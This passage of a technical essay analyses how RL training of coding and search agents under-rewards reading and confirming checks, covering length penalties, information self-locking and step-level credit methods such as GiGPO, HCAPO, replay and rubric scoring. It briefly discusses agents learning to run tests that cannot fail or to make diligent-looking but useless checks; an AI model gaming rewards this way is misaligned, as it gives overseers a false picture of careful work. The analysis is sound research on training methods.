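Even when all of a behaviour's benefit falls within the episode, that benefit may be very small if the task is small. Suppose a task has $n$ independent stages and the agent must complete all of them. It completes each stage with probability 0.90 if it doesn't read the code first, and 0.98 if it spends one step at the start reading it. Reading first therefore raises the chance of completing the task from $0.90^n$ to $0.98^n$.

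To compare how easily training could detect the difference, let $p_1$ be the success rate with reading and $p_0$ the rate without it. The number of episodes of each kind at which the gap equals its own standard error is

$$m=\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two outcomes' variances, so more random outcomes require more episodes, as do smaller gaps. A reliable comparison would need several times $m$ episodes, but the ratios of episodes needed across task lengths would stay the same.

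| Stages ($n$) | Success with reading | Success without | Gap | Gap after a penalty of 0.10 | Episodes of each kind ($m$) | Stages run ($m \times n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 6.5 | 654 |

On a one-stage task, reading raises the success rate by only 8 percentage points, because the agent would probably have succeeded anyway. A one-off penalty of 0.10 for the extra turns outweighs this gain, so training would discourage reading. On a ten-stage task, reading raises the success rate by 47 points, and the same penalty is small by comparison. The gain peaks at about 55 points near 20 stages, then shrinks because even an agent that reads first usually fails at some stage of a longer task.

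The argument for long training tasks is much weaker per unit of computation than the gap in success rates per episode suggests. A ten-stage task needs a tenth as many episodes as a one-stage task, but each episode is ten times as long, so the total computation is the same. At 100 stages, the total is nearly 40 times as large. Counting the reading step favours the ten-stage task somewhat, because the agent reads once every ten stages instead of once every stage.

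The table also assumes that training includes plenty of attempts with and without reading first. If the agent read first in only one attempt out of ten, it would succeed about 1.3% of the time on a 100-stage task, and about 87% of groups of ten attempts would have no successes. On a ten-stage task, fewer than 1% of groups would have no successes.

The stages of a real task are not independent. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this by joining school mathematics problems into chains, where each answer feeds into the next problem. Their three-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. They suggest that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

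Training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two only to 39.4% and didn't improve it on longer chains. Training only on chains of five didn't help with long chains either, because the model initially solved only 3.6% of them and rarely earned a reward. These experimental results correspond to the two ends of the table, although the model worked through each chain in a single response and could not run a check against an outside environment.

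The useful range of chain lengths ends sooner than in the table if reliability falls as chains get longer, and later if the agent can repair its mistakes. For example, if the agent notices and fixes half of its failed stages, the success rates per stage become 0.95 without reading and 0.99 with it. The gap then falls to 4 percentage points on a one-stage task but grows to 36 on a 100-stage task.

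Compounding also requires later stages that can fail independently. In the example of the sales dates, a wrong time zone could spoil every later stage at once. Checking it would then prevent a single error that decides the whole task, so the check would be worth about as much with one later stage as with ten. Long tasks show the value of reading best when the agent uses what it has read for many different decisions.

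### Penalties that charge for careful steps

A length penalty discourages reading and checking even when the task is long enough to reward them. Golubev and colleagues use a linear penalty that subtracts $1/(T-L)$ from the reward for each turn past the threshold $L$, where $T$ is the turn limit. With a threshold of 40 turns and a limit of 80, for example, each extra turn subtracts 0.025, so four extra turns of reading subtract 0.10, the penalty assumed in the table. An attempt that stays below the threshold incurs no penalty, however many of its turns the agent spends reading.

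When every attempt in a group fails the tests, the penalty alone determines the advantages. Without it, they would all be zero. Suppose eight of ten failed attempts stayed below the threshold and two went over it, for a penalty of 0.10 each. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eight shorter attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the two longer ones get −2. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. The update therefore trains the agent to make shorter attempts, even though the group contains no information about how to solve the task. This is most likely on hard tasks, where the agent may have the most to gain from further reading.

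*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training agents to judge code, describes a penalty that avoids this. It applies only to an attempt that earns at least 0.9 of the reward, is long compared with the best attempts in its group, and belongs to a group in which at least a quarter of attempts share the top score. Failed attempts and rare successes on hard tasks are therefore not penalised. Cursor's penalty, which falls mainly on easy tasks, has a similar purpose.

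The paper also reports a comparison run in which the penalty was always on. The median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. A three-point drop in one comparison is modest evidence, but it is in the direction the argument predicts. With no penalty at all, however, more attempts timed out than with the selective penalty, and the average reward declined late in training.

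A penalty can discourage checking even if it doesn't depend on the number of turns. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains a coding agent and penalizes very long responses within a turn, as well as tool and execution errors. Both penalties adjust the advantage of that turn's tokens. Penalizing malformed commands is sensible, but programmers often reproduce a bug by running code they expect to crash. A penalty that counts the crash as an error would discourage one of the most useful checks in debugging.

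A hard length limit can be the harshest penalty on long responses. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a set number of tokens and lowers that number in successive rounds of training. A correct answer one token over the limit earns the same as no answer. This rule gives an agent an incentive to drop any check that usually confirms what it had already concluded.

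Penalising effort is still reasonable, because an agent can keep gathering information long after it has enough. *CaRT* (2025) notes that seeking information may be unrewarding in the short term, but it aims to teach models when to stop, by weighing accuracy against the effort of continuing. A penalty is too high if it exceeds the value of the effort it discourages, as almost any penalty will for a check whose benefits mostly fall outside the training task.

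### Information that the agent cannot yet use

Reading has little value to an agent that misunderstands what it reads. Suppose reading would raise an agent's success rate by 50 percentage points if it always used the information correctly. Reading then adds 5 points if the agent uses the information correctly 10% of the time, and 45 points if it does so 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.10 for reading, training discourages reading until the agent uses the information correctly at least 20% of the time. An agent that stops reading gets no more practice at using what it reads, so it may never reach 20%.

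In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed this circular dependence using the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Searching for ingredients is useful only if the robot can cook with them, but it can learn to cook only once it can find them. In their experiments, the agent had one episode to gather information and a second to use it. The usual approach trains both behaviours on the reward from the second episode. That reward includes the benefit of searching, so the difficulty comes from the circular dependence, not from an episode that ends too soon.

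In the simplest example, one action reveals which problem the agent is facing, and many others reveal nothing. Each problem rewards a different action. At first the agent does not know how to use the information, so it scores badly even after taking the revealing action, and that action seems worthless. The agent then takes it only by chance. With 100 actions and a random choice 10% of the time, this happens about once in 1,000 episodes, so the agent has very few opportunities to learn what the information means.

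Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle by training the two skills on separate objectives:

1. During training, every problem has a label. The agent learns to perform the task from a compressed code based on the label, without having to search for anything.
2. The compression removes whatever does not help with the task. It would keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.
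3. A second policy learns to gather information. It earns a reward at each step for how much that step reveals about the code, less a small charge for time.
4. On a new problem, where the label is no use, the agent reconstructs the code from what it has found.

In the simplest example, Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM needs fewer samples than the usual approach by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. They also tested it in a grid world where the buses' destinations were unknown but a map showed where each one went. DREAM learned to consult the map and then take the right bus. Two methods that trained both skills on the final reward earned the same returns as an agent that doesn't explore. These were small simulated worlds, and DREAM needs a label for every training problem.

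Language-model agents start from a better position, because a pretrained model can already make some use of a file it opens. But they are still weak at using information. The agents that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied usually found the right files even in runs that failed.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found a similar circle, which they call information self-locking, in language models that learn by asking questions. In one experiment, they kept an agent's questions fixed and changed only how it updated its beliefs from the answers. With a better update method, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more strongly with the reward. Good questions had gone unrewarded because the agent used the answers poorly.

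Another of their experiments used MediQ, in which an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. Training had roughly halved the agent's dependence on the patient's answers, and the agent had also become more likely to stick to its initial judgement. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement, because training raised the score by about 20 points when the patient's answers were left intact.

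The paper's theoretical analysis has the same structure as the reading example. When an agent is poor at both gathering and using information, its current ability to use information limits how quickly it improves at gathering it. Improvement at using information depends on the current level of both skills. Self-locking also appeared under GRPO, so sampling several attempts at each task did not prevent it.

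As a remedy, Zou and colleagues shift credit within each attempt towards steps that obtained new information or used it well. They report notable improvements in 27 of 28 comparisons, but the sizes of the gains are less certain. On one task, the agent scored 18.3 with ordinary training and 80.3 with their method. When they deliberately reversed 10% of the step labels, the score fell to 40.0, but with 20% reversed it was 65.0. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, yet the agent still scored 30.3. Differences of ten or twenty points on this task may therefore reflect chance variation between training runs.

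Other recent methods address only part of the problem. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards search agents for reasoning steps that actually use the evidence they retrieved. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of steps to explore its environment before it learns its task and acts on what it found, so reading no longer competes with editing for the same turns. But an agent that doesn't know its task can't tell which facts will matter, and Liu and colleagues had criticised earlier exploration methods for gathering irrelevant information.

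### Short tasks with hidden traps

A short task can fully reward checking if it contains a trap that only a check reveals. In the sales dates example, checking the time zone raised success from 0.74 to 0.90. If a task designer chooses only cases where the agent's assumption is wrong, checking raises success from 0.1 to 0.9. By the table's formula, detecting this difference would take about one-sixtieth as many training episodes as detecting the benefit of reading in the one-stage task.

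This objection refutes any claim that short episodes under-reward careful behaviour merely because they are short. The reward for careful behaviour depends on how much it improves the score before the episode ends, minus any penalty the score applies to it. A developer can increase that improvement by adding stages, or by making mistakes more likely or more damaging. Since short tasks are also much cheaper to run, a developer who wants to teach one check may have no reason to use long ones.

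Traps solve only part of the problem. The score still leaves out next year's maintenance, and a trap does little for an agent that sees a warning but doesn't know how to respond. Traps also change how often checking is useful. An agent that meets a wrong time zone in every training task may learn to check the time zone every time, or it may learn to assume that the time zone is never UTC. In ordinary work, where assuming UTC is right 80% of the time, learning the opposite assumption would make the agent worse than it was before training.

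## Dividing credit among the steps of a long episode

A longer task can make reading more valuable, but it also leaves one final score to share among more steps. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Four begin by reading the code, and three of those succeed. The other four edit at once, and only one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would double every advantage in this example.)

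Reading first gets an average advantage of (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 4 = +0.25 over its four attempts, and editing at once gets −0.25, so training favours reading. But every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent needlessly lists a directory twice in a successful attempt, the second listing gets +0.5, the same as the step where it found the bug. In the failed attempt that began with reading, the reading step gets −0.5. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* calls this penalty on correct early actions "credit misattribution" and proposes splitting attempts at milestones so that partial progress can earn credit even when the attempt fails.

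### Why more steps mean more noise

The credit given to a habit that has no effect, such as the second listing, should average out to zero over many groups of attempts, but in a single group it often isn't zero. If the listing appears at random in four of the eight attempts, it will appear in at least three of the four successes 24% of the time, and will then look at least as useful as reading first. With 100 such habits, about 24 would look that useful in each group, and about as many would look equally harmful.

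More data separates the useful habit from the idle ones. Reading's total advantage grows by about 1 with each group (four attempts at +0.25), while the total for one idle habit drifts at random, with a standard deviation of about $0.76\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ groups. After 100 groups, reading's total is about 100, and the standard deviation of the idle habit's total is about 7.6.

However, each update adds up the pushes from all the steps. With $m$ independent idle choices, the combined size of the random pushes is about $0.76\sqrt{mN}$, so reading's push matches it only after about $0.57m$ groups, or about 6 groups with 10 idle choices and 57 with 100. All the steps share the same weights, so a random push at one step can also disturb what the agent does at another.

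*From Outcomes to Actions* describes the difficulty of separating each action's contribution as a major bottleneck on long tasks. Zhang surveys 47 credit assignment methods and finds that credit for whole episodes becomes increasingly uninformative once agents take more than 100 turns.

Most methods for scoring individual steps try to estimate the advantage of an action given what had happened so far:

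$$A(h_t,a_t)=Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the average final score if the agent takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ and then continues as usual. $V$ is the average over all the actions it might have taken at that point. In the example, $V$ is 0.5 at the first step and $Q$ is 0.75 for reading, so reading should get +0.25 in all four attempts, including the one that failed. The second directory listing should get zero.

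### A check that only confirms

Estimating this advantage is especially hard when a check finds no problem. In the example of the sales dates, checking the time zone raised the chance of success by 0.8 in the 20% of cases where the agent's assumption was wrong, and by nothing in the rest. A method that measures the check's contribution afterwards will therefore give it no credit in 80% of cases, even though the check raised the chance of success by an average of 0.16 as judged when the agent decided to make it.

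Giving zero credit in those cases does no harm if the method gives the full 0.8 in the others, because the average is still 0.16. But many methods also limit large credits or penalize extra steps. If a method capped the credit for any one step at 0.2, the check's average would fall to 0.04, and a penalty of 0.05 per check would be enough to discourage checking.

The averaging also has to span many tasks. A database's time zone is fixed within each task, so checking it will confirm the agent's assumption in every attempt at that task or in none. The agent can learn the value of the check only from many tasks that look alike when it decides whether to check, including some where the assumption is false.

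Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue more generally in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that methods that reweight rewards in hindsight often fail to separate skill from luck. When an agent checks an assumption and finds it correct, the decision to check was skill but the finding was luck. Nobody appears to have measured how step-level methods treat such checks in coding agents, so we have to infer this from the methods' formulas.

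### Comparing actions taken from the same state

If several attempts pass through the same situation, a developer can compare what happened next without training a critic. GiGPO does this by collecting all the steps at which the agent saw an identical observation and comparing the returns that followed:

$$A_t^{S}=\frac{g_t-\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal G}(g)}{\operatorname{std}_{\mathcal G}(g)},\qquad A_t=A_t^{E}+\omega A_t^{S}$$

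The group $\mathcal G$ contains the matching steps, $g_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, $A_t^{E}$ is the usual advantage of the whole attempt, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight. If five attempts reach the same kitchen, and the two that open the fridge succeed while the other three fail, opening the fridge gets positive credit and the alternatives get negative credit. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 90.8% when trained with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% with GRPO. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes these scores and builds on the method.

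Comparisons within such small groups can mislead. Suppose seven of eight attempts take the usual action from a shared state and three of them succeed, while the eighth tries an unusual action and happens to succeed. The unusual action gets a step advantage of +1 based on a single observation. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* shows that rare, lucky actions can receive overly large advantages in this way, which makes training oscillate later on. It proposes calibrating the credit before each update. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) addresses a related error by no longer comparing actions from states that look alike but develop differently afterwards.

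Matching by observation creates a problem for reading. Two agents may see the same screen even though only one has read the relevant file. If GiGPO puts them in one group and the informed agent then makes a better edit, the edit gets the step-level credit, although the reading made it possible. A variant called HGPO also groups steps by their recent history, which should help if the reading was recent enough.

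The granularity paper's own method, GACA, keeps GiGPO's comparison but changes how much weight it carries at each step:

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A_t^{E}+\lambda_t A_t^{S},\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1)$$

The score $c_t$ measures how surprising (improbable) the agent's response was, relative to its average response in that attempt. The step comparison gets 75% of the weight when the response is of average surprise, and all of the weight when it is twice as surprising. The idea is that an agent's output is less predictable where it has a real choice to make.

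In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with only whole-attempt credit, 84.6% with only step credit, 93.1% with an equal mixture of the two, and 96.9% with GACA. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, which suggests that the placement of the weights matters. But GACA's figure comes from one training run, and its lead over the equal mixture is only about five of the 128 test tasks.

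Comparing attempts from the same state gives little credit to a check that confirms an assumption. All the attempts query the same database, so if its dates are in UTC as assumed, the agents that check succeed about as often as those that don't. GiGPO's default discount of 0.95 makes the step credit slightly negative, because the agents that check finish one step later. On tasks where the assumption is wrong, checking gets a large positive credit. These methods can therefore reinforce checking over a varied set of tasks, but not on a task where the check only confirms the assumption.

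### Judging a step in hindsight

Hindsight methods ask whether an action looks more likely once the outcome is known. The reasoning rests on Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(a\mid h,\text{success})}{P(a\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid h)}$$

In the eight-attempt example, half of all attempts read first, but three-quarters of the successful ones did. The ratio on the left is therefore 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. The ratio on the right is also 1.5, because attempts that read first succeed 75% of the time and attempts overall succeed 50% of the time. Editing at once has a ratio of 0.5, and an idle step has a ratio of 1. An exact hindsight ratio would therefore recover the value of each action without replaying anything.

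Language-model agents can phrase an action in countless ways, so nobody can count how often each occurs. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, let the model estimate the ratio itself, in a method called HCAPO:

1. After a successful attempt, they add its final state to the prompt and measure how probable the model now finds each action that it took.
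2. They divide that probability by its average over the attempt, and clip the result to a set range.
3. They multiply the ratio by the discounted final reward, standardize the product across the group, and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.
4. In successful attempts, they set any negative hindsight credit to zero.

With the same seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO achieved a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, HCAPO achieved 73.8% and GRPO 66.1%. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

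HCAPO's approximation can misjudge an action because it compares the action's hindsight probability with those of other actions in the same attempt, whereas the exact ratio compares it with the action's own probability beforehand. A routine step such as listing files is easy to predict with or without knowledge of the outcome, so it may score well above the average even though its exact ratio is 1. An unusual step that solved the task may score low because it looks improbable even in hindsight. The formula also can't distinguish between the steps of a failed attempt, because it multiplies every ratio by a final reward of zero.

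HCAPO's hindsight includes the final state, which may show the model that the dates were in UTC all along. A check that confirmed this then looks unnecessary. It still keeps its ordinary share of credit, because HCAPO removes negative hindsight credit in successful attempts. But it gets none of the extra credit that goes to steps that look essential in hindsight. If hindsight included only the fact of success, a confirming check would score well, because the ratio would reflect how useful checking is across all the cases that look the same beforehand.

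### Measuring changes in belief

Another approach pays the agent for becoming more confident in the right answer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* introduces ΔBelief-RL, which uses the change in the probability that the agent assigns to the target solution. In its simplest form, this credit is

$$c_t=b_t(y^{*})-b_{t-1}(y^{*})$$

where $y^{*}$ is the target solution and $b_t(y^{*})$ is the probability the agent gives it after step $t$. Only the training system needs to know the answer. When the credits for an episode are added up, everything cancels except the final belief minus the initial one, so an agent can't earn more by repeating a check whose result it already knows.

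ΔBelief-RL trained agents on synthetic interactions and consistently outperformed training on outcomes alone. The gains carried over to applications such as customer service. The agents also kept improving when interactions ran longer than in training, which is consistent with having learned a general habit of seeking information.

Of all these approaches, this one treats a confirming check most favourably. Suppose the task is to name the time zone, and the agent is 80% sure that it is UTC. If the check confirms UTC, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.8 to 1, and the check gets a credit of +0.2. If the check finds a different time zone, the probability of the right answer rises from at most 0.2 to 1, and the credit is at least +0.8. The check gets positive credit in both cases, even if every other attempt at the task succeeds.

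The size of the credit can still differ from the value of information. An agent that is 99% sure gets only +0.01 for confirming its assumption, even if it is wrong far more often than it believes. An agent can also get +0.2 for an observation that did not change its decision to submit UTC.

In software repair, many different patches may be correct, so a useful discovery could lower the probability of reproducing one reference patch by leading the agent towards a different solution. A developer might instead track the agent's belief in a specific fact, such as the location of the bug, but someone would have to choose which facts matter.

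### Replaying a decision

The most direct way to find out what a step contributed is to return to that point, take a different action and compare the results. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching, reading passages and verifying claims. It restores the state of the tools at a saved decision point and runs two continuations, one beginning with the action the agent chose and the other with a feasible alternative. The same frozen agent completes both, and the difference in final score, $D$, is a noisy measurement of the choice's value relative to the alternative.

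Replaying every decision would require far too much computation. A predictor therefore gives each action a provisional credit $d$, and the training system replays a random selection to correct it:

$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}(D-d)$$

Here $q$ is the probability of replaying the decision, and $S$ is 1 if the system replays it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $q$ makes up for the decisions the system does not replay, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor.

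The alternative used for comparison must depend only on what was known before the decision, not on the action the agent chose. If the system could choose a different comparison for each action, it might always compare a good action with an equally good one and give neither any credit. When Meng and colleagues allowed the comparison to depend on the action, their agent's score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, fell by 1.5 points.

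With replay, the agent gave a correct answer and identified all the supporting evidence on 36.8% of MuSiQue questions and 56.7% of questions on HotpotQA, a similar test. These scores were 3.9 and 4.2 points higher than those of a baseline that ran the same kind of replays but used the results differently. A single update from identical data gave no detectable advantage, so the gains accumulated over many updates. For the same number of training attempts, replay used about twice as much computation as training on the final score alone. At the largest computation budget on MuSiQue, replaying decisions chosen uniformly at random worked better than choosing them with the selective rule.

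This credit can be noisy, for example when a check confirms that an assumption was right. Suppose the predictor estimates that checking the time zone is worth 0.16 on average, and the system replays one decision in five. If the system doesn't replay the check, the credit stays at +0.16. If it does, and both branches succeed because the assumption was right, the credit becomes 0.16 + 5 × (0 − 0.16) = −0.64. If the assumption was wrong and only the branch with the check succeeds, the replayed check gets 0.16 + 5 × (1 − 0.16) = +4.36.

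The average over all tasks is still 0.16, but it depends heavily on rare, large corrections. In Meng and colleagues' diagnostics, the top 1% of decisions carried about 26% of the total weight of credit. Their mathematical analysis shows that a replay from one saved state measures a decision's value only in that state. Measuring its value given the information the agent had requires averaging over the states the agent could have been in. Replay therefore avoids the confirming-check problem on average across varied tasks, but not in an individual task.

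Replay also undervalues a check that the agent would otherwise have made a turn later. The frozen agent completes both branches, so if it normally checks before submitting, it may check on the next turn of the alternative branch. Both branches then succeed, and the first check gets no credit.

Credit is also hard to divide between two checks that catch the same error. If either check alone would raise the chance of success by 0.8, deleting one while keeping the other changes nothing, so scoring by deletion gives each zero. The Shapley value, which Li and colleagues adapt to credit assignment, averages each part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts, so it would give each check 0.4.

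### Scoring steps against a rubric

All the methods so far need either some successful attempts or a target answer, but successes may be rare early in training. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful signals, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

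Their method scores each step against a rubric, a list of conditions that a language model writes before training. Evidence items reward the discovery of relevant facts, Execution items reward completed parts of the task, and Invalidity items penalize malformed or impossible actions. The step reward has two parts:

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,r_t^{F}+\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

The first part, $r_t^{F}$, adds up the items the step satisfies. $\Phi_t$ is the weighted total of the positive items satisfied so far, so the second part rewards an item only the first time it is satisfied. The final score still contributes its own advantage. With a seven-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than competing methods.

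An agent gets full credit for checking the time zone if the rubric lists it as a relevant fact, even if the check only confirms a correct guess or the attempt later fails. Otherwise, the check gets only its share of the credit for the final outcome, so the rubric's author has to anticipate which facts are worth checking.

Learned process reward models replace the written list by predicting a score for each step. Such a model could learn from many similar cases how often checking helps, and so give a check that only confirms an assumption the average value of checking. Tan and colleagues note that these models rely on expensive human annotation and are vulnerable to noise, which limits how well they work in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned which steps look diligent might also score a useless check as highly as a useful one.

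### The criticism that process rewards pay for appearances

An earlier version of Meng and colleagues' paper, *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, objects that existing process rewards are "mostly correlational" because they reward steps that resemble retrieval, reflection or verification without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. An agent trained on such rewards could learn to run tests that cannot fail.

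The method in that version, CVT-RL, intervenes on the step instead. It deletes the step, substitutes another action or piece of evidence, or alters a tool's output, and then a frozen agent completes the episode. CVT-RL averaged 78.9% success across question answering, household and science simulations, and web tasks, compared with 75.4% for a baseline with the same counterfactual information and 71.8% for a non-causal method with the same computation.

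TRCA partly addresses this because its Evidence items reward a fact that the environment reveals, not the act of looking, so a test that reveals nothing should earn nothing. But TRCA only reduces the reward for repetition and doesn't eliminate it. Suppose five Evidence items share a total budget of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first confirmation of the time zone earns 0.2, and a second still earns 0.1, because the agent receives the first part of the reward again. The rubric also doesn't measure whether the agent used the fact.

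Counterfactual credit has the opposite weakness. Deleting a test that could have exposed a bug but happened to pass doesn't change that episode's outcome, and neither does deleting a test that could never fail, so careful and empty checks both get zero credit. Every step also gets zero credit if both branches of its replay fail, which is likely when successes are rare. CVT-RL's objection to rewarding diligent-looking steps is sound, but measuring contribution in single episodes would not by itself teach an agent to be careful.

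*VICT* (2026) ties step credit more closely to the grader. It breaks a program's final test into separate conditions, such as whether a flight booking is complete, within budget and on the right route, and traces each condition back to the actions that support it. This makes it harder for an agent to earn credit for an irrelevant check. A check that confirms the agent's assumption probably also earns less credit, unless the system can trace one of the grader's conditions to it.

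*TCPO* (2026) starts from a score at every turn, which it then has to convert into credit. For example, if six of ten tests pass both before and after a turn, that turn should not get credit for all six. TCPO compares each score with several reference points, including counterfactual alternatives from the same history. To limit computation, it uses the counterfactual comparison only at surprising turns. As with replay, a confirming check should get little credit from that comparison in a single attempt.

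Ablations give a little evidence that crediting individual verification steps is worthwhile. Meng and colleagues replaced replay credit with the ordinary final-score advantage for one type of action at a time. On MuSiQue, the score fell by 1.2 points without replay credit for search, 1.1 without it for verification and 0.7 without it for reading. The drops for search and verification are about as large as the typical variation between training runs, and the drop for reading is smaller. Meng and colleagues suggest that removing credit for reading lowers the score least because the value of reading is easiest to predict beforehand.

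### Credit from the agent's own citations

An agent can also report which steps it relied on. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, train agents that summarise their work when the context fills up, and require each summary to cite the earlier turns that contained critical evidence. The training system multiplies the attempt's advantage by a weight for each turn, $A_t=w_tA$, according to which attempts cite a matching turn:

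| Attempts that cite a matching turn | Effect on the turn's advantage |
|---|---|
| At least two successes and no failures | Largest boost in successful attempts |
| Both successes and failures | No change |
| At least two failures and no successes | Stronger penalty in failed attempts, especially early in training |
| One success only | Standard boost in the successful attempt |
| None | No change |

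The comparison between attempts prevents the agent from earning extra credit just by citing everything. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a collection of documents to answer difficult questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so the larger gap is about seven questions. Gains of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks make the result more convincing.

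The rule for mixed outcomes can deny a boost to a step that helps. In the eight-attempt example, if every agent that reads the code cites it, reading appears in three successes and one failure. It therefore gets no boost, although it tripled the success rate. Reading's ordinary advantages still average +0.25, but citation adds nothing to them.

A confirming check is especially likely to fall under this rule. The agent may well cite it, because the summary needs to record that the dates are in UTC. But the check didn't affect the outcome, so agents will cite it in failures as well as successes, and Self-Credit will usually return its weight to 1, leaving it with its ordinary share of the outcome. If the check happens to appear only in failed attempts, and in at least two of them, it gets a stronger penalty.

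Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the result. This simplification is reasonable for separate searches but fits less well when an edit depends on a file the agent opened earlier.

### Written corrections

A number can tell the agent that a step was bad, but a sentence can explain what it should have done. Cursor used written feedback to train Composer 2.5, the successor to its Composer 2 coding agent, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If the model made an incorrect tool call, the developers inserted text into its context that suggested better calls, and then used the correct output to teach the model. One simple way to write the idea is

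$$a^{*}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t,\text{hint}),\qquad \text{then increase } \log\pi_\theta(a^{*}\mid h_t)$$

The model first uses the hint to produce a better action $a^{*}$, and training then makes that action more likely without the hint. This corrects the step where the mistake occurred without penalizing the other steps for it.

Written feedback could work well for a check that confirms an assumption, because a reviewer can judge the decision to check by what the agent knew at the time. A hint such as "find out which time zone the database uses" is good advice whatever the answer is. But the reported use is to correct incorrect tool calls, and forgetting to check is not an incorrect call. Such feedback wouldn't reward a check the agent made, and it would teach the agent to make a check it had skipped only if the reviewer noticed the omission. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times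 as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so the new model's overall scores don't show how much the written feedback contributed.

### Where researchers have tested these methods

Most of the evidence comes from household simulations, online shopping and search. ALFWorld and WebShop have become the standard tests, and several methods have published success rates with the same seven-billion-parameter model:

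| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, updated training framework | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

The gap between GRPO and each of the other methods is large. The differences among the step-level methods are much less reliable, because they come from separate papers with different training set-ups. GiGPO's ALFWorld score is almost five points higher in an updated framework, which is more than the gap between the original GiGPO score and HCAPO's. The updated GiGPO run on WebShop also allowed 30 steps per episode, compared with 15 in the original.

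These tasks are short compared with software repair. GACA's tests capped ALFWorld episodes at 50 steps, and Meng and colleagues' agents took about six or seven actions per question, while coding agents can average more than 60 turns on SWE-bench. The tasks also suit the methods better than a large repository might. Agents in a simulated kitchen often return to identical states, but two coding agents that have made different edits may never share a state again. A search question has a short answer whose probability is easy to track, and replaying its last few actions is fast, whereas a replay in a repository could involve dozens more turns and a full test run.

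Success rates alone don't show whether an agent has learned to look before it acts. Meng and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence. On HotpotQA, their agent took 5.9 actions per question, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary baseline, and exact repeats fell from 9.6% of actions to 6.0%. Yet it missed necessary evidence in only 7.8% of all cases, compared with 10.9%. It had become better at choosing what to look up. When the researchers removed or altered the facts behind an answer, it responded correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the replay baseline.

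There is less evidence for coding. TCPO improved success on code generation as well as on agent tasks, but writing a program for a stated problem requires much less exploration than finding a fault in an unfamiliar project. Composer 2.5 works on full software projects, but its published scores come from a model that also had more training tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of finer credit. None of this work tested whether finer credit would make a coding agent read more carefully in a large repository or teach it to drop the checks that usually pass.

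## What training on longer episodes changes

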